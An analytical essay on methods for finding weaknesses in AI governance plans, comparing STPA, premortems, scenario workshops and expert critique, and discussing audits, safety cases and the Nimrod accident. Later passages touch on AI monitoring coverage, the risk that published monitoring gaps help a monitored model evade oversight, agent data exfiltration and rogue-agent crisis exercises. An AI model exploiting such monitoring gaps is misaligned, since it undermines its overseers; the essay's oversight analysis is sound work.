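An experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978 suggests that noticing what a finished hazard analysis leaves out is harder than one might expect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, in which participants saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches, such as battery problems and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". The participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

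Some people saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the six branches. If those people had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have moved the whole share of the missing branches into "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it:

| Group | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had noticed the gap | "Other" in the pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
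| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, adjusted more for the missing branches than the students did. With the same tree, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "other", while the students moved about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which understates this difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

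In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start, even though removing causes from a diagram doesn't make a car more reliable. A regulator could get the same false assurance from a fault tree of an AI developer's safeguards that omits some causes of failure.

The participants were estimating percentages, and nobody had asked them to search for gaps. A reviewer asked to find gaps might do better, like the doctor who noticed the missing allergy checks. Still, an outside reviewer would be wise to read the governance plan and write down its weaknesses before looking at anyone else's diagram of it.

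### Firms that adapt to the rules

Structured analysis can miss how companies change their behaviour in response to rules. If a law requires safety tests before a model's public release, a developer can keep its strongest model in-house for longer and use it there untested. An analyst who treats the developer as a step that either works or fails will miss this, because the developer has broken no rule. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar response to levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage can end up higher than before. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP for their study partly because it assumes a process with a clear intended design, not one in which somebody is working against the controls. Supporters of hazard analysis can reply that an analyst can give the developer goals of its own and ask, for each rule,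 what a company that wanted to avoid its burden would do next. This would catch the in-house use, but it works less well when the regulator responds with a new rule and the company adapts again, because each round changes the system that the analyst has drawn.

### What careful analysts could do about it

In defense of hazard analysis, several of these failures arguably came from using too little structure. In STPA, analysts ask whether an action could be missing or mistimed. A team that asked this about "give the dose" and "start the treatment" would very likely have noticed omitted doses and delays. The warfarin clinic's workshops were also short, and nine of the ten participants wanted more time.

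Stricter prompts would not have helped with the handovers, because the prompts apply only to what is on the map. For that problem, Potts and colleagues recommend "fuzzy boundaries". When someone raises an issue outside the analysis, the group should write it down and regularly check whether the boundary needs to move to include it. They also want analysts to justify the boundary with other evidence, such as past incidents. Either habit would probably have kept patients' understanding of their treatment from being left out, and the first takes almost no effort.

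They also suggest that analysts could start from the functions a service must fulfil, such as "patients understand their treatment" or "the clotting test is accurate", instead of the steps its staff take. STPA is closer to this approach than FMEA is, since analysts using STPA start from losses and work out what control would prevent them. The hospital results are therefore weaker evidence against STPA than against the methods the hospitals used.

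Several teams would find more risks than one team would. If each team independently found 35% of the risks, two teams would find about 58%, three would find 73% and four would find 82%. These figures are too optimistic for teams with similar backgrounds, which will tend to find the same risks. Extra teams using the same map would still miss the risks outside it, so it makes more sense for a second team to draw its own map than to check the first team's table.

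Shebl and colleagues advise teams to consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. It is already normal in STPA to consult a system's designers, managers, policymakers and operators, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. By that standard, an STPA that two people do at a desk from published policies is a weak version of the method.

The defence is convincing, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim, because whatever comes from the interviews is expert critique. If staff had told the analysts about the handover problem, the analysis could still have helped to trace the consequences or identify who could fix it.

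Widening the boundary also has a drawback. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the developer's losses appears to understate the stakes, because society can suffer losses that the developer does not. They kept the narrow boundary because they feared that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. They may be right about a single study, but then somebody else has to examine what that study leaves out.

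### Plans that cross agencies and countries

AI governance plans can involve many more handovers than a warfarin clinic does. A developer in one country may rent computers in a second and serve customers in a third, with a different regulator in each. If six organisations all have to deal with one another, there are 15 relationships between them, and information can be lost in any of these.

If each organisation analyses its own work, the developer's FMEA table ends when somebody sends an incident report, and the regulator's begins when the report arrives. A report that goes to the wrong office appears in neither table, even if every organisation has carefully covered all its own steps.

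One clinic is weak evidence that the worst problems generally lie between organisations. But the MIT group found an unclear split of safety tasks at NASA, which suggests that analysts can find such problems if their map includes both sides. Analysts of an international plan could do the equivalent by following one thing, such as an incident report or a copy of a model, through every organisation that handles it. They would need someone from each organisation in the room, as the clinic's governance board had, because the sender of a report often doesn't know what happens to it afterwards.

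Getting those people may be difficult. A government can decline to explain how its security agencies would handle a warning, and a company may not want a foreign regulator to see its internal procedures. Expert critics face the same obstacle, but they can at least point out that nobody knows what happens at the border, while an analyst may be tempted to draw an arrow there and assume the connection works.

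Critics of a new plan also lack the main advantage that the clinic's staff had. The staff knew about the handovers because investigators had traced the causes of incidents in which patients were harmed or nearly harmed. A treaty that has not come into force has no incidents to investigate. Its critics have to rely on experience from elsewhere, such as how slowly governments have shared warnings about diseases or unsafe aircraft, and hazard analysts can use that experience too.

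## Would a scenario workshop or a premortem do as well?

Reviewers of a treaty that has never operated have no incidents to investigate, but they can imagine one. They can act out a crisis in a scenario workshop, or hold a premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. Each takes a few hours and, unlike STPA, doesn't require drawing a control structure first. If these exercises reveal the same weaknesses as STPA, a regulator that only wants a list of weaknesses has little reason to pay for an STPA.

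Existing studies of STPA can't rule out that a scenario workshop or a premortem would do as well. The staff who used STPA at the US nuclear regulator, for example, also had a fresh perspective, time set aside for the work and permission to criticise. A workshop or a premortem can offer all three, plus a few prompts of its own.

### Assuming that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein made the premortem popular among managers. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then tells them it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

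*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a session on software for planning air campaigns. Someone who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, an executive pointed out that the team had no time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had raised this in a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

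In both stories somebody already knew about the problem, and the exercise gave them a reason to speak. The same could happen inside an AI company, where an engineer may know that a promised safeguard doesn't work. Outside critics don't need permission to criticise a governance plan, so a premortem would probably add less to their work.

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says showed a 30% increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the study showed only that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. If a reviewer lists 13 weaknesses in a plan instead of ten, the extra three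 are useful only if they are correct.

Klein later tested the premortem with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. In their 2010 experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons did. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

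Lower confidence is only an improvement if the plan was worse than people thought, and a change in confidence can't show whether it was. The recovery in confidence is more worrying because it may be false assurance. People who have just written fixes for their own list of problems may feel that they have dealt with the plan's weaknesses, when they have dealt only with those on the list.

The best evidence that premortems produce better reasons is an experiment on 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which presents the premortem as a way to find rare and catastrophic risks. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had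 only a contact fuse.

A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying the serious risks that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario. That last result matters most because it compares the teams' risks with real events, not just with the panel's opinion.

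The experiment was small, with between 17 and 25 teams. It also compared the premortem with brainstorming, in which people are often reluctant to criticise one another's ideas. Expert critics of a governance plan set out to find fault, so the premortem might have a much smaller advantage over them.

People who use premortems at work are enthusiastic about them. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, concluded from almost eight years of use that premortems find risks "far more efficiently" than other techniques, with up to 60 found in about half a day. But the SWIFT group at the London warfarin clinic listed 61 in two hours, and neither count is much evidence of quality. In an article for the Atlantic Council, a former leader of a Pentagon review team recalls that the team learned something new from the premortem in each of a couple of dozen reviews, though it might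 also have done so from another day of argument.

### What intelligence analysts gain from structure

Intelligence analysts, like critics of a governance plan, must judge from incomplete evidence what governments and organisations will do. After their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, US agencies made more use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to expose weak reasoning. One such technique is to list the assumptions behind a conclusion and question each one.

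For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce read 63 intelligence papers, 18 of which showed some use of a structured technique. They judged that those 18 covered a broader range of possible outcomes, while the others tended to rest on the assumption that current trends would continue. They did not compare the accuracy of the two groups.

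The broader range is to be expected, because ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, a technique meant to make analysts consider several outcomes. The analysts may also have chosen it for unusually open questions. Similarly, an STPA table has more entries about timing than a critic's memo because analysts using STPA have to ask about it.

Controlled experiments provide a stricter test. Several have used the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

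Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation into two groups. Analysts in one group had half a day of training in the technique and then used it, while analysts in the other used whatever approach they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, with figures for how common each was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

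| | Used the technique | Worked freely |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Took the tribes' shares of the population into account | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The third row leaves out nine of the free workers because the researchers could not judge their consistency. Guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time, so neither group did well. The technique made people more thorough but not noticeably more accurate.

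The second row suggests one reason. The Conda were 30% of the population and the Acanda 5%, and the man's final chances of belonging to them were 46% and 8%. Dividing each chance by the tribe's share of the population shows how well the 12 facts alone fitted that tribe. This gives about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the Acanda, so the facts fitted both about equally well, and the man's chances differed because the tribes differed in size. The technique has no step for considering group size, and most people who used it ignored that information. The FMEA group at the warfarin clinic set aside patients' understanding of their treatment for a similar reason.

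The two groups also behaved more alike than you would expect from their instructions. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, and 16 of the 25 who worked freely drew a table without being told to. Experts who have no set procedure may still be quite methodical, which would make it harder for any formal method to improve on their work.

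Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, analysed the same trial of 50 analysts and found that those using the technique gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, ran a separate trial in which 191 law students chose questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Students who learned the technique and students who had only read about bias judged the suspect's guilt similarly. Only about a third of those who learned the technique said they had used the table.

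*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. Groups of professional analysts used a new structured technique on an online platform, and their reports were better reasoned, by 1.37 standard deviations, than those analysts wrote with their usual methods. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average report from the platform would score higher than about 91% of the ordinary ones. But the platform combined the technique with group work and new software, so the technique may account for only part of the difference. The study also measured the quality of the reasoning, which doesn't establish that the reports' conclusions were correct.

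These trials are an imperfect guide to hazard analysis, because choosing the best of four explanations is a different task from listing what could go wrong. The closest result is in the first row of the table, where structure clearly helped people cover everything. Even that task was easier than hazard analysis, since the analysts had all 12 facts on the page, while an analyst of a governance plan has to notice a duty that nobody has written down.

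### Acting out an AI crisis

In the game Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI developers competing to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Its three lead facilitators drew lessons from games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They describe races between players that destabilised the game's world, and international agreements that proved fragile.

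This testimony is useful because a control structure doesn't handle well how players respond to each other's latest moves, but it is the facilitators' own account of games they ran. If a game rewards players for getting ahead, they will probably race, which is weak evidence about what real governments would do. The reasons players give for breaking an agreement may be more informative than how often they break one.

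RAND, a US research organisation, has run many shorter exercises. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

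In other exercises, serving officials made the decisions. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In Canada, a think tank and the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet held a full-day exercise in the spring of 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which followed from that exercise, recommends that governments immediately start to assess and address the most challenging scenarios.

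These exercises mostly prepare governments for a crisis. They are less suited to testing the plan meant to prevent one, because they start after prevention has failed and the organisers tell the players what has happened. A game that opens with a briefing for ministers skips the failure that mattered in the Medicare breach, when the Australian government heard nothing for months. To test a governance plan, organisers would have to start earlier, give players the plan's actual rules and let the player running the developer decide whether to tell anyone.

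Acting out a story can also make it seem more likely than it is. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Supporters of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people for several futures, not to predict one. That is a fair defence of a crisis exercise, but it doesn't help an official deciding which of a plan's weaknesses to fix first.

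### One plan under three exercises

The invented plan from earlier, with its 72-hour notice and its power to withdraw a model, shows how the exercises differ. Suppose the regulator's staff hold a premortem and assume that a dangerous model stayed in use for three months. A junior lawyer might write that the director would never withdraw a popular product just before an election, which the lawyer may know and an outsider could only guess. But the starting assumption limits what the exercise finds, because people explaining why a model stayed in use have little reason to mention the hospitals that would suffer if it were suddenly withdrawn. A second premortem on that failure would take only another hour or so.

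In a workshop, one player could play the developer and another a rival that plans to launch next week. The developer's test finds a dangerous capability on a Friday afternoon, and the player has to decide when the 72 hours begin. A critic can write in a memo that developers might delay, but the other players see what excuse the developer gives, whether the regulator accepts it and what the rival does next.

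Asking about duration, as STPA requires, showed that nobody can lift an order. Players would discover this only if the game lasted long enough for someone to want an order lifted. A premortem team could also easily miss it, because the problem arises after the plan has worked.

Most of these supposed strengths follow from the design of the exercises, and researchers have measured only a few of them:

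| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Assuming that a plan has failed produces more reasons | Measured |
| Assuming that a plan has failed produces better reasons | Measured, against brainstorming but not against expert critique |
| Structured techniques lead to more accurate political judgements | Measured for competing hypotheses, with no clear gain |
| Workshops expose rivalry and hesitation that reviewers on paper would miss | Argued from design, with support from facilitators' accounts |
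| STPA exposes missing duties and feedback that the cheaper exercises would miss | Argued from design; STPA has found such gaps, but not in a comparison with these exercises |

### The missing trial

A trial could compare free critique, premortems, workshops and STPA. The organisers would need at least four governance plans. Two would be adaptations of real laws or safety frameworks, each with 12 planted gaps, such as a deleted deadline or a report that goes to nobody. The other two would be real, unpublished drafts, so that no participant could have read criticism of them.

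Whoever plants the gaps could easily decide the result by choosing which kinds to plant. STPA would do well if every gap were a missing duty, and workshops would if every gap were a rule that rewards whoever cheats first. Supporters of each of the four approaches could therefore plant three gaps in each adapted plan and then take no further part.

The organisers would form teams of four with similar mixes of expertise, perhaps a machine learning engineer, a lawyer, a former regulator and someone who has worked at an AI developer. They would assign the teams to methods at random. Every team would have eight hours and a facilitator who knew its method well, which would answer Leveson's complaint about comparisons that use STPA beginners. Time spent drawing a control structure would count towards the eight hours. A premortem team that finished early would start again with a different failure.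 If each team logged when it made each finding, the organisers could also compare the methods after two hours, when a quick exercise might be well ahead.

The number of teams needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose free critics find six of the 12 planted gaps on average, with a standard deviation of two gaps between teams. A trial would need about 16 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if another method finds eight. With four methods, that makes 64 teams and 256 people, who would spend 2,048 hours in total if each team analyzed one plan. This is a lot of expert time, but RAND's 52 exercises took more than 1,400 player hours. Detecting an improvement of only one gap would take four times as many teams, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

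Teams of AI agents could test the design cheaply on hundreds of plans. Such a pilot would reveal little about the effect of giving people permission to criticise, because agents don't have to worry about offending a boss.

An editor would remove signs of the method, such as the term "unsafe control action", from the findings before the judges saw them. The judges would count false alarms as well as real and useful findings, so a team could not win by listing everything. For the unpublished drafts, the judges could ask the authors whether an apparent gap was real.

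To judge whether a finding was new, the organisers would count how many free-critique teams had also made it. If five STPA teams reported a gap and none of 16 free-critique teams reviewing the same plan did, STPA would probably be the reason they found it. A free-critique team's chance of finding the gap could still be as high as about one in six, because all 16 could have missed it by chance. The organisers should also record whether each team followed its method, since few of the intelligence analysts followed theirs.

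If all four methods found about the same number of real gaps, the gains in earlier studies probably came from extra hours and fresh people. A regulator looking for weaknesses could choose the cheapest exercise. If premortems and STPA did equally well and both beat free critique, asking reviewers to assume the plan had failed would be enough to get the improvement, and modeling the control structure would need some other benefit to be worth doing.

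A split result seems most likely. STPA teams might find more missing duties and gaps in feedback, while workshop teams might find more rules that fail under competition. A regulator would then need both methods for an important plan. For a minor plan, it could choose STPA if it worried more about confusion, or a workshop if it worried more about cheating.

The case for STPA would be strongest if it also found more of the gaps that other people had planted and more of the real weaknesses in the unpublished drafts. A lead on the planted gaps alone would be much weaker evidence, because STPA might only be good at finding omissions that real authors rarely make.

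Free critique might also perform best. That would suggest that following a procedure distracts experts from more important matters, such as the size of the tribes in the intelligence trial. Reviewers could still use the prompts afterwards to check for omissions.

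## Does a written hazard analysis make a governance plan easier to audit?

Even if free critique found as many weaknesses in a governance plan as STPA did, a regulator might still want the STPA, because other people could check it. Besides looking for what is wrong with a plan, as a critic does, an auditor has to find out what the developer examined, what it decided to do about each problem, and whether it carried out those decisions. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors will need material to inspect.

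### One chain from loss to evidence

A record is traceable if a reader can follow each entry back to the reason for it and forward to what somebody did about it. In the invented plan, a developer that finds a dangerous capability has to notify the regulator within 72 hours. The STPA turned up a way around this, in which the developer starts counting only when its managers confirm the result. With a requirement and some evidence added, the chain looks like this:

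| Link | Entry | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: People die or are injured because someone misused a model | |
| Hazard | H-1: A model with a dangerous capability is available to the public | L-1 |
| Unsafe control action | U-1: The regulator issues no order while a dangerous model is in use | H-1 |
| Cause | C-1: The developer starts counting the 72 hours when its managers confirm the result | U-1 |
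| Requirement | R-1: The 72 hours start when the test system records the result | C-1 |
| Evidence | E-1: The test system's time stamps and the regulator's register of notices | R-1 |

Suppose the test system recorded a dangerous capability on 3 March, the managers confirmed it on 24 March, and the regulator received the notice on 25 March. The developer would count one day, from confirmation to notice. Under R-1, the deadline passed on 6 March and the notice was 19 days late. An auditor can see this from two dates, without knowing anything about pathogens or AI. The auditor would still have to ask whether anyone at the developer can edit the time stamps.

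The auditor can also start from the losses and look for chains that stop early. For example, the plan lets nobody lift an order that is no longer needed, so the chain that starts with people losing a service they depend on has no requirement and no evidence. Conversely, a requirement that leads back to no hazard may have been copied from another industry and no longer do anything.

Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts can rank their results by the losses each result traces back to. An auditor with only a week could therefore begin with the entries linked to deaths. The links also help identify what to recheck after a change. If the developer replaces its test system, E-1 shows that somebody has to check whether the new one still records the time of each result.

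A critic could have written that the deadline is easy to evade because the developer decides when it begins. That sentence is as accurate as the table and much quicker to read, and a good critic might propose the same repair. But few critics also identify the two records that would show whether the repair is working.

### What the analysts dismissed

Most essays also leave out points the critic considered and rejected. At NASA, this made it impossible to tell whether the expert reviewers had missed the extra risks on the MIT group's list or had thought of them and left them out.

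A hazard analysis can include the entries its analysts rejected and their reasons for rejecting them. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down their assumptions and any losses they deliberately excluded. Carlucci and colleagues report two patterns that they drafted and then dropped from their study of how safeguards can weaken at an AI developer. In one, data would leave the company through the side effects of an agent's work. They judged this unrealistic given the security measures they had assumed, which include limits on how much data can leave employees' devices. They dropped the other because it turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality.

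The first reason is useful to an auditor because it depends on an assumption the auditor can check. If a company doesn't have those limits, the rejected pattern may be realistic there. The second reason is harder to challenge because the analysts explain it in half a sentence and don't say where ordinary software quality ends and loss of control begins.

When the analysts merged two table rows or removed a controller that duplicated another, they left the old number unused so that references in earlier drafts would still work. Readers can see from a gap in the numbering that an entry used to be there, and ask about it.

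Traceability connects only things somebody wrote down. The cloud company that could switch off the invented developer's model was missing from the control structure, so the record would have no chain for that company, even though every chain it did have could be complete.

### Turning unknowns into requests

When analysts have only public documents, many of their chains end in something they cannot find out. The published plan depends on each of these unknowns, and Carlucci and colleagues argue that each should become a specific request for disclosure. They argue the same for any safeguard whose existence or effectiveness outsiders have to take on trust.

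Their STECA analysis found, for example, that the public documents do not name anyone responsible for reporting safety incidents to the regulator. That finding might lead to a request that the company say which role sends the report and how that person learns that the 15-day limit has started. The company can answer or explain why its arrangements work without such a role. If a critic complains that "accountability is unclear", the company can reply that it takes accountability seriously, and nobody can tell whether that answers the complaint.

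A written description is enough to satisfy some requests, such as who may pause a model. It cannot show whether a safeguard still works a year later. For that, Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report figures at regular intervals, including:

- the time between an alert and somebody's response to it
- the amount of AI-written code compared with the number of people available to review it
- the number of exceptions to the rules on permissions and sandboxes, and how old each exception is.

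They say that current AI regulation generally doesn't require this kind of information.

For example, a company might grant an AI agent access to a restricted system for a two-week project and forget to withdraw it. Its safety framework would not change, but a list of exceptions and their ages would show that this one was 14 months old.

Companies already publish a few figures of this kind. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that human review follows about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. In the analysts' description of a typical developer, the unmonitored traffic comes mostly from custom or local set-ups. An auditor would want to know what people use those set-ups for, because even a tiny share of the traffic could include some of the riskiest work.

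Publishing everything would create a new danger because a list of gaps in monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. That could include the monitored model, and developers already withhold details of the gaps from it. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose giving the public only totals or redacted figures and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a private firm under contract.

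This seems a sensible compromise, but it requires outsiders to trust the auditor instead of the company. They see only the totals, so they cannot tell whether the auditor read the rest carefully. Unlike a national institute, a private firm that depends on the developer for its next contract also has a reason not to press too hard.

### When two analysts disagree

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would reach different results. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which they say allow others to audit analysts' judgements but don't eliminate them.

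Their own study supports this claim, perhaps unintentionally. A reader can see that the table of controllers has no row for the company's board and that the analysts counted only losses to the developer. Someone who disagrees with either choice can change it and check which findings still hold. This would be much harder with the C+ grades from the Future of Life Institute's panel, because a reader would have to guess how each panellist weighed the evidence.

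An auditor who can see a judgement may still be unable to say whether it was good enough. Suppose a developer gives the regulator a list of 50 hazards, and the regulator pays a second team to analyse the same safeguards. The second team also lists 50, but only 17 appear on both lists, as happened when two hospital teams carried out an FMEA of the same drugs. The regulator now knows of 33 hazards that the developer left out. The developer may have been careless, or any two competent teams might differ by that much.

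To decide, the regulator would need to know how much competent teams usually differ and whether the 33 include anything a competent team should never miss. Nobody has established either for AI developers. An auditor could still ask the developer to respond to each of the 33, which would be worth doing whoever was at fault.

### The nuclear regulator's doubts

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered this problem after learning STPA. They wrote a section of the report by Thomas and colleagues on what the agency would need before it could rely on such an analysis. They had just used STPA to find flaws that professional teams had overlooked, and they thought it would be a good complement to the agency's existing reviews.

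They worried most about a particular case, in which a company installs a safety system with no backup of a different design and argues that this is acceptable because an STPA has identified all the significant hazards. If the analysis missed something, nothing else would catch it. The staff listed what they lacked for judging such an application:

- They had no sufficiently specific criteria for evaluating the results of a hazard analysis.
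- They had no criteria for the competence of the people who carry out an STPA or verify one, although the results depend on it. The same problem extends to the company's suppliers.
- They could not tell whether the documents that go into the analysis were good enough. A vague safety requirement, for instance, gives testers nothing definite to test.
- They did not know what other evidence they would need, since an STPA produces requirements but cannot show that the finished system meets them.

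Every item applies at least as strongly to an AI safety framework. Nuclear engineers have detailed designs to analyse, while the STECA analysts had to piece together a picture of a typical developer from policies, risk reports and blog posts. The invented plan shows why the last item matters, because R-1 is a good requirement but doesn't help the regulator until somebody compares the dates.

By the end of the seminars, the NRC's staff could already do part of the job. When the organisers gave them STPA documents to review, they spotted and corrected common mistakes and raised important questions that needed answers. Leveson and Thomas supply short checklists for this kind of review, which include checking that each controller gets the feedback it needs to carry out its responsibilities. An auditor of a governance plan could learn to use these fairly quickly. But a checklist mainly helps find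 errors in what the analysts wrote, and an auditor has to know how the company really works to notice a controller they left out.

Some of the missing criteria have since appeared. In March 2025, the standards body SAE International published an STPA standard for all industries, and STPA's founders have set up an organisation to certify people who use the method. A standard can help an auditor judge whether analysts followed the steps, though it can't guarantee that they thought of everything. The certificates would be more credible if someone other than the method's founders issued them. The NRC's staff suggested a more demanding model, the agency's own system for licensing reactor operators.

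Nobody has criteria for judging an essay of expert criticism either, but a formal analysis can do more harm when it is wrong because people are more willing to rely on it. For example, a company is unlikely to ask a regulator to waive a backup system on the grounds that an essay found no problems.

### Paperwork that reassures

The loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft shows how much harm that reliance can do. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems did most of the work on the safety case, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

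The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but QinetiQ still signed off the work.

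The Nimrod had what supporters of auditing ask for, including a written list of hazards and an independent organisation to check it. Traceability meant that anyone who counted the open entries could see the failure, but it did not ensure that anyone would count them. The file's existence also gave officials a reason to believe that somebody had dealt with the danger. An AI company with a long table of hazards and an auditor's signature could be in the same position.

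Safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander named this problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). Safety work is probatively blind when it makes people more confident than its findings justify. A useful test is whether the work could have produced an unfavorable result. If the people doing a hazard analysis would have approved the plan whatever they found, their approval is not evidence about the plan.

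Approval from an auditor who rarely refuses it is weak evidence that a governance plan is sound. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and an auditor approves 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. Approval then raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to only about 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If the auditor approved just 20% of the unsound plans, approval would raise the chance to about 83%. Both auditors could write equally long reports, so a reader comparing them would learn more from how often each has refused approval and what the companies changed as a result.

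Expert critique can reassure people falsely too. A minister who gets a letter from three eminent professors saying they have read a plan and have no major concerns may feel as confident as one who receives a 200-page analysis. But the professors may have read only the summary, or may have skipped incident reporting because each assumed another would cover it, and nobody could tell from the letter. By contrast, the Nimrod Review could count the hazards BAE had left open because BAE had recorded them.

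That is an advantage, but in the Nimrod's case it came three years after the crash. The record would have helped earlier only if someone with the time, knowledge and authority to object had read it while the aircraft were still flying. If a regulator has no such person, a short, blunt critique may serve it better than a hazard analysis, because officials will at least read the critique and are less likely to mistake it for proof that the plan is safe.

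### What the new auditors will be able to check

The six companies that agreed to hire auditors are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They had already signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, but it set no deadlines. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

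The announced milestones do not mention a hazard analysis method or specify how much of a company the auditors will examine. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", and the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor who read this narrowly would test only models and sandboxes. That audit would miss most of the gaps in the STECA table because they concern people, such as who may pause a model.

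OpenAI has gone further in its published documents. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

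A safety case is an argument that the company has dealt with the dangers, and a hazard analysis lists the dangers that the argument has to cover. Without that list, a safety case can be persuasive about every danger it mentions and still omit others. The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. An auditor could reasonably ask how OpenAI decided that these were the right things to cover.

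The law gives auditors a little more to check. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from its own use of its models. The framework must also explain how the developer uses outside parties in its assessments, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for more detail. Signatories agree to identify risks through a structured process, develop scenarios for how those risks could lead to harm, and make particular people responsible for managing them.

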